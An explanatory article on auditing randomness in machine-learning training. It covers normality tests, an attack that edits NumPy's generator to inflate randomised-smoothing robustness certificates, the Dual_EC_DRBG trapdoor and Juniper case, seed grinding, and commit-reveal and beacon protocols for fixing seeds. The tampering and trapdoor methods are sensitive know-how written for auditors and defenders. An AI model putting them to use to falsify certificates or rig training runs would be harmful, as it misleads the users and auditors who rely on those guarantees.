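Converting perfectly random bits into Gaussian numbers can introduce errors, so the Gaussian numbers need their own tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test sorts the sample and, at each value x, compares the fraction of the sample below x with the fraction the bell curve predicts. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions. For n numbers, a gap above roughly 1.63/√n gives a p-value below 0.01.

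The Shapiro–Wilk test compares the sorted sample with the values expected in a sorted Gaussian sample and gives a score W between 0 and 1. A Gaussian sample scores close to 1. The test is very good at detecting a non-Gaussian shape, but it does not check the average or the spread.

The choice between them matters for the mistake described earlier, a Box–Muller program without its factor of 2. Its numbers are too small but still follow a bell curve, so they pass the Shapiro–Wilk test however many the auditor collects. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can catch the mistake because it compares the numbers with the intended bell curve. The largest gap is about 0.083, so a sample of around 400 numbers is enough to reach the threshold on average.

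### A falsified robustness certificate

Dahiya and colleagues falsified a robustness certificate by tampering with its random noise, and also checked which tests would detect this. The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, which estimates how far an attacker would have to alter an input to change a model's answer. Users apply randomised smoothing to a finished model, but its noise comes from the same libraries that supply starting weights and privacy noise.

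The user makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each and counts the model's answers. Suppose the most common answer has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up pB. Then no change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the winning answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

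The program can only estimate pA from a sample, so it uses a cautious low estimate and assigns the remaining probability to the runner-up. The formula then becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25, a pA of 84.1% gives a radius of 0.25, and 97.7% gives 0.5.

The guarantee depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the noise varies too little from copy to copy, the model's answers agree too often and the calculated radius is too large. The user then ignores dangerous inputs inside that radius. Dahiya and colleagues cite an earlier test on a large image dataset, where the chance of finding a harmful change was 17% within 1.5 times the true radius and 53% within twice the true radius.

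The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The first attempt replaced the Gaussian noise with another kind. Uniform (evenly spread) noise inflated many radii, but the model then classified 140 pictures correctly instead of 374, which a user would notice.

Next they edited NumPy's source code for PCG64. NumPy's Ziggurat method uses eight bits of each 64-bit integer to pick a strip under the bell curve, one for the sign, and 55 for the position within the strip. One edit cleared the sign bit, which made negative numbers positive. Another halved the strip's index, which pulled the result towards zero. A third skewed the position bits, but at most it roughly doubled a radius. The table shows the strongest and weakest versions of the two more effective edits.

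| Edit to the generator | Largest inflation of a radius | Radii inflated more than 1.5 times | Frequency test: passes out of 1,000 | Shapiro–Wilk p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 991 | 0.203 |
| Every negative number made positive | 81-fold | 28% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| One negative number in five made positive | 18-fold | 9% | 299 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Every number pulled towards zero | 41-fold | 26% | 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
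| One number in five pulled towards zero | 6-fold | 7% | 309 | 0.045 |

No single version of the attack was both hard to detect and able to inflate radii up to 81 times, although the paper's abstract describes the attack as both. The 81-fold version failed the frequency test on all 1,000 sequences of a million bits. It also lowered the number of correct answers from 374 to 314, but Dahiya and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as insignificant.

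The 81-fold figure is also less alarming than it sounds. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is about 0.80, reached when all copies of a picture agree. A picture whose radius grew 81-fold must therefore have started below 0.01, so the winning answer had barely more than half the votes. An honest rerun with new noise typically moves a radius near zero by a few thousandths, so a picture certified at 0.001 could get 0.006 by chance. The results include no comparison of two honest runs, so part of the 6-fold figure may be due to chance too. The percentages in the table are better evidence that the attack works.

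The weakest edit, which changed one number in five, passed a single Shapiro–Wilk test on 5,000 numbers at the 1% level. But when the team ran the same test on 1,000 batches, it detected this edit even with only 100 numbers per batch.

The frequency test also detected it, at about the sample size the power calculation predicts. Halving the strip number always sets the first of its eight bits to zero, when that bit would otherwise be a one half the time. This happens to one number in five, so about 49.84% of the output bits are ones. A generator with that bias still passes about 94% of the time over 100,000 bits, but should pass only 29% of the time over a million. That is close to the 309 in 1,000 that Dahiya and colleagues measured, and their pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits.

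The attack is hard to detect only if the user tests a tiny part of the noise. NIST's recommended minimum for the frequency test is 100 bits, and a user who tested only that many would learn nothing. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture takes about 31 million Gaussian numbers, made from 2 billion bits. Running the frequency test on all of these bits would give a test statistic s of about 139, and 2.6 is enough to fail.

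An auditor with the seed would need far less, because running an unmodified copy of NumPy from the same seed would almost always give a different fifth number.

Dahiya and colleagues recommend using several tests to check whether a sample of about 100,000 numbers follows a bell curve, because different tests were good at catching different edits. A good generator may fail one of them. For example, unaltered PCG64 failed the Lilliefors test, a variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, at that sample size.

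### Two mistakes in the comparison with other generators

PCG64 is not on NIST's list, and Prabhu and colleagues note that none of NumPy's generator algorithms are cryptographically secure. Dahiya and colleagues are therefore wrong to call PCG64 a NIST-certified, cryptographically secure generator. The mistake does not affect the attack, which changes the integers after the generator has produced them and would work just as well on the output of a certified cipher.

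Their results for the Mersenne Twister also look wrong. It failed 12 kinds of test on all 1,000 sequences, including the frequency test, which checks the number of ones, but passed the linear complexity test 989 times. The generator is so widely used that someone would probably have noticed if it produced the wrong number of ones.

The Mersenne Twister probably failed these tests because of the file format. The team saved 64-bit integers from every generator, but the Mersenne Twister makes 32-bit ones. If the program padded each one with 32 zeros, only about a quarter of the bits would be ones, and the frequency test would fail every time. The padding would also explain the failures on the rank test, which arranges the bits in 32 × 32 grids, because every second row would contain only zeros. Dahiya and colleagues call the failures "good news", since the Mersenne Twister is not meant for security.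 If the padding explanation is right, we can learn nothing about the generator from these failures. The generator is insecure because anyone can rebuild its state from 624 outputs, and SP 800-22 has no test for that.

### Testing during training

The full NIST suite takes hours to run, so Dahiya and colleagues considered continuous testing impractical for machine learning. RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, uses lighter tests. It first searches a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. The user then imports RNGGuard at the start of a Python program, and it replaces those functions in memory without changing the library's files.

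In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded by the operating system when a PyTorch program draws numbers without specifying one, and it substitutes a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. In dynamic mode, it also tests the numbers in samples of 100 while training runs. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous values and, for whole numbers, Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares how often each value appears with how often it should. A p-value below 0.01 triggers a warning.

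Prabhu and colleagues measured the cost by training ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for one epoch.

| Training | Extra time in static mode | Extra time in dynamic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy noise | 47% (22 seconds instead of 15) | about 780% (132 seconds) |
| With privacy noise | 16.5% | 650% |

They then sped up dynamic mode for private training. The unoptimised version took 571 seconds, against 55 without RNGGuard. Letting training continue while the main processor ran the tests cut this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence of numbers cut it to 108. The figures don't quite match, since 571 seconds is about 940% more than 55, not 650%. The fastest version still roughly doubles the training time, and an attacker who knows that it tests only every tenth sequence could alter just the other nine.

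RNGGuard flagged a crude attack in which Prabhu and colleagues changed PyTorch's function for starting weights to return evenly spread numbers instead of Gaussian ones. Subtler faults would probably get through, because each test uses only 100 numbers. At that size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap has to exceed about 0.16 to be flagged, which is twice the average gap left by the missing factor of 2. Dahiya and colleagues' subtlest edit also passed this test in batches of 100 and began to fail only in batches of 1,000. A working generator triggers a false warning in about one test in a hundred.

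Static mode makes an auditor's replay harder because the program must record every seed RNGGuard supplies. RNGGuard also runs inside the developer's program, where the developer can remove it, so it does little for an auditor who distrusts the developer. It does help an honest developer who worries that a library is flawed or compromised.

Prabhu and colleagues also tried DeltaSiege, a program that looks for violations of differential privacy. It runs a noisy computation many times on two datasets that differ in one entry and checks whether the results differ more than ε and δ allow. They tested the Gaussian noise of Opacus with both a secure generator and PyTorch's ordinary one, trying six combinations of ε and δ ten times each.

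DeltaSiege reported 36 breaches in 60 runs with the secure generator and 32 with the insecure one. These runs used Opacus's protection against rounding errors, which can themselves leak information. Without the protection, the counts were 59 and 60. The breaches therefore came from something other than the generator, and Prabhu and colleagues point to rounding and sampling flaws. The insecure generator got a slightly better result because DeltaSiege examines only how the noisy results are distributed, and the two generators' noise has practically the same distribution. The generators differ in how easily an attacker can compute the noise, which DeltaSiege doesn't test.

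### Why no test of the output can be enough

The strongest generators give the clearest example of what testing can't do. Let G be a cryptographically secure generator. By definition, for every efficient test T, the two probabilities

P[T raises an alarm on G(seed)] and P[T raises an alarm on truly random bits]

differ by a negligible amount, if someone draws the seed at random and does not give it to T.

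Now suppose an attacker draws a seed at random, keeps a copy, and gives the auditor G's output as if it came from a trustworthy source. The attacker can compute every bit, past and future, yet no efficient test will raise an alarm noticeably more often on this output than on truly random bits. Keeping a copy of the seed doesn't change the output, so such a test would distinguish G's output on a random seed from true randomness, which contradicts the definition.

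The proof assumes that the generator is secure. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but cryptographers believe that AES in counter mode is one. The proof also requires a random seed that is too long to guess. If the attacker used seed 42, the auditor could run the generator from 42 and compare its output with the attacker's numbers. If the seed had only 32 bits, the auditor could try all 4.3 billion seeds.

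The usual tests don't reveal seed grinding either, because the chosen seed still gives a genuine output of the generator. Even an auditor who guesses what the developer was selecting for may learn little, because the same result can occur by chance. In the run on eight examples, a shuffle with a randomly chosen seed puts example 8 first one time in eight.

Tests of hardware generators have the same limit. Help Net Security's *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (2026) describes guidance from ETSI, a European standards body, on generators that measure quantum processes. Their output can look random in every test while predictable noise from a power supply or sensor gives an attacker clues about later numbers. ETSI therefore recommends examining the whole device as well as its output, and wants devices to record the time, software and source of each batch of numbers.

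## Generators that failed: Dual_EC_DRBG and others

Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NIST approved in 2006, let anyone who knew a secret number connected with its design predict its output without seeing the seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the design, and there is strong but incomplete evidence that it planted the weakness. Other generators failed by accident, and auditors need different checks to find those faults.

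### How the trapdoor works

A point on an elliptic curve is a pair of numbers (x, y) that satisfies a fixed equation, and a rule for adding points combines any two into a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number n means adding n copies of it. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to find n from the original point and the result.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points, P and Q, on a standard curve known as P-256. Its hidden state is a number s. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. From the state s₁, the generator computes

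output: r₁ = x(s₁Q)

next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)

and releases r₁ without its top 16 bits. Someone who sees the output can work back to the point s₁Q, but not from there to s₁.

Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying s₁Q by d gives s₁ × dQ, which is s₁P, and the first coordinate of s₁P is the next state. The attacker can therefore find the next state without knowing s₁.

A toy version drops no bits and uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with P = (5, 1) and Q = (7, 11). Adding Q to itself gives P, so d = 2. If s₁ is 3, the generator outputs x(3Q) = 13 and moves to the state x(3P) = 10. The attacker sees only the 13. Two points have 13 as their first coordinate, (13, 7) and (13, 10), and doubling either one gives a point whose first coordinate is 10, the new state. The attacker can then compute the next two outputs, 9 and 16.

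In the real generator the attacker also has to guess the 16 missing bits, which makes 65,536 candidates. About half are not the first coordinate of any point, so around 32,000 possible states remain. The attacker computes the next output from each and compares it with the actual next output. In 2007, Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment. With that much output, at least one wrong candidate should still match by chance about four times in ten, so an attacker may sometimes need another byte or two.

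A suitable d exists for every Q on this curve, because the number of points is prime. The danger depends on whether anyone knows d. A designer who picks a secret number and multiplies P by it to get Q can compute d immediately. Anyone else would have to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects elliptic-curve encryption.

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) summarise an attack they and others ran on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A TLS server sends some random numbers openly and uses others to make secret keys. The team did not know the real d, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with their own. With 16 processors, they recovered the state in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security. Another version took about an hour because it sent only 28 consecutive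 bytes, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16. Microsoft's library took up to three hours. The fourth library, OpenSSL, held a US government certificate, but its Dual_EC_DRBG did not run until the team fixed a bug that made its self-test fail every time.

### From draft to withdrawal

NIST's standard grew out of a banking standards group's project. NIST and NSA employees did most of the work, according to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* by John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard. In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied by email that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key can compute d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated openly, but that NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

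By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the trapdoor. They applied for a patent on ways to use it and ways to avoid it. The US Department of Defense reviewed the application and saw no need to keep it secret, so it became public in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed.

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator had a separate flaw. It dropped too few bits, so its output was slightly biased. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack in May, but NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias. Dropping many more bits would have removed the bias and closed the trapdoor.

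The standard explained how users could generate their own points, but it also required manufacturers to use the default points for FIPS certification.

In March 2007 NIST revised Dual_EC_DRBG. Users could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request, and in the 2006 version this often blocked the attack because the next state no longer followed from s₁P alone. The revision added a state update at the end of every request, before the next request's extra input was mixed in, which restored the attack for anyone who could guess that input. NIST's stated reason was backtracking resistance, which protects past output if an attacker later learns the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have provided that protection.

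Shumow and Ferguson presented their attack that August. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and they suggested dropping about half of each output or using a new random Q for each copy of the generator. NIST kept the algorithm and wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from NSA. By then dozens of commercial libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" and advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. NIST (2013) also conceded that the standard had never described where the default points came from. The following April NIST (2014) announced that it had removed the algorithm from its draft revised standard, citing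 its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in BSAFE. RSA had made it the default in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. The company denied signing a secret contract to build in a generator it knew was flawed, but its statement did not deny the payment. In 2014 its chairman, Art Coviello, said that RSA had trusted the government's guidance, and he blamed NSA for misleading the company.

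### What is proved and what is inferred

The mathematics proves that anyone who made Q from a secret number could predict the output. It can't show that NSA kept the number, and nobody outside the agency has produced it. The documents establish that NSA supplied the algorithm and stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q, and that certification depended on the default points. Any conclusion beyond this is an inference. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that NSA engineered the weakness, but it did not publish the memos.

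Richard George, a former NSA technical director, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted an approved generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. An honest designer could have made Q from a random number and then destroyed the number. But hashing a public value to get Q would have shown everyone, with little extra work, that the designer had no trapdoor. It is hard to see a legitimate reason for forbidding discussion of that option, and the certification rule contradicts George's account of a free choice. In 2015 NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 "regrettable" but did not say that anyone had planted the trapdoor.

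NIST approved a generator whose safety depended on whether one unnamed party had destroyed a number, and NIST had no way to check. An auditor can recognize this problem without settling the question of intent.

### How NIST came to approve it

Kelsey (2015) attributed the failure partly to NIST's reliance on NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that NIST lacked. In an internal draft, he had introduced the passage on such generators as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys". He also mentioned poor record-keeping, a committee member who championed the algorithm, and an editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism. Another obstacle was that outsiders normally had to pay to read the banking group's drafts.

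After the disclosures, NIST asked its advisory committee to review how the agency writes cryptographic standards. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the committee concluded that NIST may ask NSA for advice but must be able to assess and reject it. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer who contributed to the review, thought the generator might have done little direct damage, since few people may have used it, but that it had considerably damaged NIST's credibility. NIST (2014) told its advisers that it was re-evaluating its formal agreement with NSA.

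The public process worked in one respect, since outsiders found both the bias and the trapdoor from the published text. But NIST left the algorithm in place for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. An official standard is therefore better evidence when independent experts have examined it and the standards body has acted on what they found.

### The changed point in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sold firewalls whose operating system, ScreenOS, used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. Outside researchers compared versions of the software and found that in 2012 someone had replaced Juniper's Q with a different point. Anyone who knew the d for the new Q could decrypt recorded VPN traffic from the firewalls.

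Juniper had said that ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. The researchers found that a programming mistake made the software skip that generator, so raw output left the device.

An intruder took over the trapdoor in Juniper's firewalls by changing only one constant. The firewalls kept working normally, and the company noticed nothing for about three years. The case is a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made by cryptographers, that only the party that planted such a trapdoor can use it.

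### Accidental failures

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL after a debugging tool had flagged them. One of those lines mixed all outside entropy into the generator. He had first asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, where nobody warned him. The only input that still varied was the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. It had at most 32,768 values, so for any one type of key and processor, Debian machines could produce only about 32,768 different keys, or at most 15 bits of min-entropy. An attacker could generate the complete list in advance. Debian disclosed the fault in May 2008, about 20 months later.

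Each key looked random, so tests on one machine would have passed. Comparing keys from different machines would have exposed the fault quickly. If the process numbers were spread evenly, a set of about 213 keys would have a 50% chance of containing two identical ones, and 1,000 keys would contain about 15 matching pairs.

RDSEED is a processor instruction that gives programs random bits from noise circuits on the chip. AMD (2025) confirmed that on its Zen 5 processors, including data-centre models, the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction could return 0 far too often while reporting success. The 64-bit form worked correctly. A program that filled a seed only with output from the faulty forms might get long runs of zeros, while one that mixed several noise sources would lose much less randomness.

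AMD advised using the 64-bit form, hiding the instruction from software, or treating every 0 as a failure and trying again. The last option adds almost no overhead, since a working 32-bit instruction returns 0 only about once in 4.3 billion calls. Fixes arrived between late October and late December 2025, depending on the model. The first report of the fault appeared on the public Linux kernel mailing list, not through AMD's confidential channel.

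Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* (2026) describes a mistake in jsrsasign, a JavaScript library for digital signatures. When the library ran on a server, its wrapper code kept it from finding the computer's secure generator, so it fell back without warning on the clock and Math.random(), JavaScript's ordinary generator. It filled a 2,048-bit key this way, but Math.random() has only 128 bits of internal state, which an attacker can reconstruct from its output.

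### Constants with an origin anyone can check

Designers can avoid some suspicion by taking constants from a source that leaves them little choice. Cryptographers call such constants nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. The Blowfish cipher takes its constants from the digits of π, and NSA itself used the square roots of the first eight primes in its SHA-2 hash functions.

For Dual_EC_DRBG, Brown and Vanstone's patent application proposed hashing a public seed and using the result as the first coordinate of Q. This would have been very effective, because a designer could try a billion seeds and still not know d for any of the resulting points without solving an elliptic-curve discrete logarithm each time.

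The method is weaker when the designer can recognise a useful result. NSA supplied a seed for each of NIST's curves, including P-256, and hashing the seed gives one of the curve's constants. Reversing the hash is infeasible, so NSA could not have picked a curve first and then found a seed for it. But it could have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness known only to the agency. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, called such fears unfounded but offered a prize in 2023 for the origin of the seeds.

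In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* traced the seeds to timestamps. The seeds came from a standard C-language generator started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998, not from hashing a joke sentence, as NSA's Jerry Solinas had remembered. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how a Claude model found that certain bits in several seeds were always zero, a sign of this generator. The model then ran the generator backwards to its starting values, ten of which were plausible dates. The program that produced P-256 was started on 16 August 1997, and P-256 was its 1,842nd candidate.

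Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, repeated the calculation and estimated how much choice NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶. Allowing for a choice among the first 16 valid candidates multiplies this by 2⁴, so NSA had at most about 2³⁰ options, roughly a billion. The most worrying attack that critics had proposed needed about 2⁷⁰. Nobody has found why about half of the valid candidates never became published curves, or where the curves' base points came from. The base point of P-256 is also the point P in Dual_EC_DRBG. The timestamps do not explain the origin of the generator's other point, Q.

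Even a designer who derives a constant from a number like π has many choices to make. Perhaps 17 numbers, such as π, e and √2, are equally respectable starting points. With seven well-known hash functions and eight ways of writing a number in bits, that makes 952 derivations. Two further details with ten reasonable options each, such as where in the digits to start, bring the total to 95,200. If one constant in 50,000 has a property the designer wants, the designer can probably find one and then publish only the derivation that produced it. Bernstein (2016), in *Standardization for the black hat*, presented the BADA55 project, which used a respectable-looking derivation to put the digits BADA55 into a curve's constants. Valsorda likewise doubts that any choice is objectively best, since people can argue rationally for many.

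The same problem affects training seeds. A developer can defend 42, 0, 1, 1234 or the date of the run as a natural choice. In a shuffle of eight examples, the chance that at least one of these five seeds puts example 8 first is 49%, if each example is equally likely to come first. Unlike the designer of a hashed Q, the developer can see the result of every seed.

### Which check would have caught each failure

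| Case | Tests of the output | Reading the source or specification | Demanding the constants' origin | Being able to replace the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Found the bias, not the trapdoor | Showed that a trapdoor was possible | Would have blocked approval | Limited the damage after 2013 |
| Juniper | No | Yes, by comparing versions | Yes, if the device recomputed Q | Only after discovery |
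| Debian | Only across many machines | Yes, but reviewers missed it | Not relevant | Little help, as the seed was at fault |
| AMD | Yes, on the raw values | No, the circuit isn't public | Not relevant | Yes, with the 64-bit form |
| jsrsasign | No | Yes | Not relevant | Little help, as the seed was at fault |

Tests work best close to the physical source. Once a program has hashed RDSEED's values, tests can no longer detect the excess zeros. Reading the source code could have caught several of these failures, but only if the reader knew what to look for. Debian's flaw went unnoticed for 20 months even though the code was public.

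In a training run, a trapdoor in the generator mainly threatens random draws that must stay secret, such as privacy noise, because the developer already knows its own seed. Dual_EC_DRBG would also be a poor choice for training because it is thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

If a developer learns of a fault in a generator and replaces it mid-run, every later draw changes, so the training transcript has to record the replacement. An auditor should also ask for the reason, since the developer could use a reported fault as an excuse to pick a new seed after seeing how the run was going.

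## Fixing seeds so that nobody can choose them

Even with a short seed and a generator fixed in advance, a developer can try a thousand seeds and keep the best one. To prevent this, the seed has to come from a source the developer doesn't control.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to rule out their backdoor: the customer who outsources training supplies the randomness, the developer proves that it sampled the randomness correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the randomness together. All three assume a mathematical proof that the training ran correctly, and producing that proof takes much more computation than the training. They also assume that the developer only runs a standard algorithm, but a developer hired for its expertise makes many choices that the seed doesn't determine.

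### Why the data and code have to come first

Suppose the auditor announces that the shuffle of eight examples will use seed 7. With the toy generator, seed 7 always puts example 2 first. A developer who wants a certain example first can then store it as number 2. A replay with the announced seed will confirm the shuffle, even though the developer chose which example came first. The developer could also control the order by changing the code, for instance to read the data sources in a different order.

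Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, set out a safe order of steps for random audits, such as picking polling places to recount. Applied to training, it looks like this:

1. The developer fixes the data, code, settings and software versions. It writes down which future public random value it will use, how, and what happens if that value never appears.
2. It publishes H, a hash of all this.
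3. The random value appears.
4. Anyone can compute the seed, Z = hash(H ‖ random value), where ‖ means joining end to end.
5. The program hashes Z with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to get separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and dropout, and training begins.

Because H is part of the seed, changing a single comma in the data after step 2 would give a different seed.

The procedure works only if the program always turns the same seed into the same draws. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five types of graphics chip, given the same seed, produced identical random integers in PyTorch only when asked for 40,960 numbers or fewer at a time, so the team split larger requests into pieces of that size.

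The order also matters when an auditor picks which parts of a run to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, warns against revealing these choices one epoch at a time, because a dishonest developer can safely fabricate the rest of the run once the last check has been revealed. The auditor should therefore draw the checks after the developer has committed to the whole run.

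### A seed from the auditor or from a joint coin flip

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor waits for H and then sends a random number. Everyone else has to trust the auditor, who could have agreed on the number with the developer, or could have searched for one that harms the model.

A joint coin flip removes the need for this trust. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) introduced the problem using the example of a divorced couple who want to decide over the phone who gets the car, when neither will accept a coin that only the other can see. With hashes, the auditor picks a long secret random number a and publishes its hash. The developer then publishes its own random number b. The auditor reveals a, everyone checks it against the hash, and the seed is hash(H ‖ a ‖ b). The developer chose b without knowing a, and the auditor fixed a before seeing b, so neither could aim for a particular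 seed. More parties can join, and one honest party is enough to make the seed unpredictable to the rest.

The last party to reveal its number can compute the result before anyone else and refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) lists this "last revealer attack" among the known problems of such schemes. If the parties start again after a refusal, the refuser gets a second draw. In the run on eight examples, that raises the chance of getting example 8 first from 12.5% to 23%. If the group carries on without the missing number, ten colluding participants who reveal last can choose among 1,024 seeds. Theorists proved in 1986 that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can remove this advantage completely unless most participants are honest.

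This matters less in an audit, where a refusal can carry a penalty. In the order above, only the auditor can refuse, so the developer gains nothing unless the two collude. If the developer reveals last, a refusal should count as a failed audit.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon publishes new random values at fixed times for anyone to use. NIST runs one that releases 512 bits every 60 seconds. Each release, called a pulse, includes a number, a time and a signature. It also includes the hash of the previous pulse, so NIST can't change an old pulse without being detected. NIST's format for beacons has been a draft since 2019, and the agency was still developing it in January 2025.

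A user of a single beacon has to trust its operator, who could calculate pulses in advance and pass them to the developer. After Dual_EC_DRBG, some auditors may not want to rely on NIST alone. Kelsey and colleagues therefore describe how to combine two beacons. Each pulse contains the hash of a random value that the operator will reveal in the next pulse. The user collects one pulse from each beacon, waits a minute for the next pulses, checks that the revealed values match the hashes, and hashes everything together. If one operator is honest, the other had to commit to its value before it could see the honest operator's value.

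drand spreads the trust within a single beacon. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs its quicknet network, which produces a value every three seconds. Each participating computer (node) holds a share of a signing key. When enough nodes combine their shares, they produce a signature for that round, and the hash of the signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the nodes can't choose among several.

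*quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023) described a network of 22 nodes, 12 of which had to cooperate to produce a value. Twelve colluding nodes could compute every future value, although according to drand's *Security Model* they couldn't change any of them. Prediction alone is harmful for a training seed, because a developer who knew next month's value could fit its data to it. An attacker who knocks enough nodes offline can also halt the beacon, so the developer has to say in advance what will happen if the value doesn't appear.

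A beacon doesn't help if the developer can pick a pulse after it is published. NIST's beacon produces about 525,600 pulses a year, and a developer could search them for a convenient one. Kelsey and colleagues recommend that users who don't publish their commitment in advance use the noon UTC pulse, preferably on the first of the month, and explain any other choice.

The auditor also needs evidence of when the developer published H. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) solves this for a related task, choosing which items of a private dataset an auditor may see. The data holder sends its commitment to several independent servers, which return signed receipts with the time. The draw uses the drand round that comes two after the current one, three to six seconds later, and the servers reject commitments that arrive too late.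 Backdating fails if at least one of the required servers is honest. The same method would work for training seeds.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the training seed from the previous block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict. The seed also depends on the trainer's identity, so a thief who copies the finished model can't pass off the training record as their own.

### Privacy noise from a secret seed

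The seed for privacy noise must stay secret, so it can't come directly from a public pulse. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) adds that the privacy guarantee fails even with a secret seed if the developer selected it by a rule an attacker could repeat, such as taking the seed that gives the best model.

A developer can combine a beacon with a secret by picking a long random number k and including a commitment to k in H. When the pulse appears, the noise seed is hash(k ‖ pulse). Outsiders can't compute the seed without k, and the developer couldn't choose k to suit a pulse that didn't exist yet. The developer can give k to an auditor it trusts, but others would need a cryptographic proof that the program used k. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has a similar private mode, where the data sampler's seed is a hidden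 input to the proof, but hiding a seed doesn't by itself show that nobody chose it.

### A seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues avoid outside randomness by computing the seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. It hashes every record, joins the hashes, appends r, and hashes the result to get the seed s. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the data order. The developer can also hold out the last records in that order as a test set, which stops it from choosing an easy one. An auditor needs only r and the hashes of the records to recompute all this.

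To see how one record affects the order, take the nine words of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as nine records. To keep the example short, leave out r and hash the whole sentence at once. The common hash function SHA-256 gives a result that begins d7a8 fbb3 07d7 8094 69ca 9abc b008 2e4f 8d56. Hand these nine numbers (written in base 16) to the nine words and line the words up from the smallest number to the largest. The order is

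3, 8, 5, 4, 9, 6, 7, 1, 2.

Now change the last record from "dog" to "dog." with a full stop. The hash begins ef53 7f25 c895 bfa7 8252 6529 a9b6 3d97 aa63, and the order becomes

8, 6, 2, 5, 7, 9, 4, 3, 1.

No word keeps its place. In a real run, the starting weights would change completely too.

Choi and colleagues designed this seed to stop a developer from forging a second training history for a finished model. A forger might claim to have started from random weights that were in fact already close to the finished ones, or craft examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Crafting such an example requires knowing the weights at the moment the model will read it, but adding the example changes the seed, and therefore the weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues argue informally that no other starting weights would lead to the same model, and they name exceptions,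 such as a linear model, which ends up near the same weights wherever it starts. They also can't rule out examples that would push almost any model in the same direction, though they knew of no way to make them.

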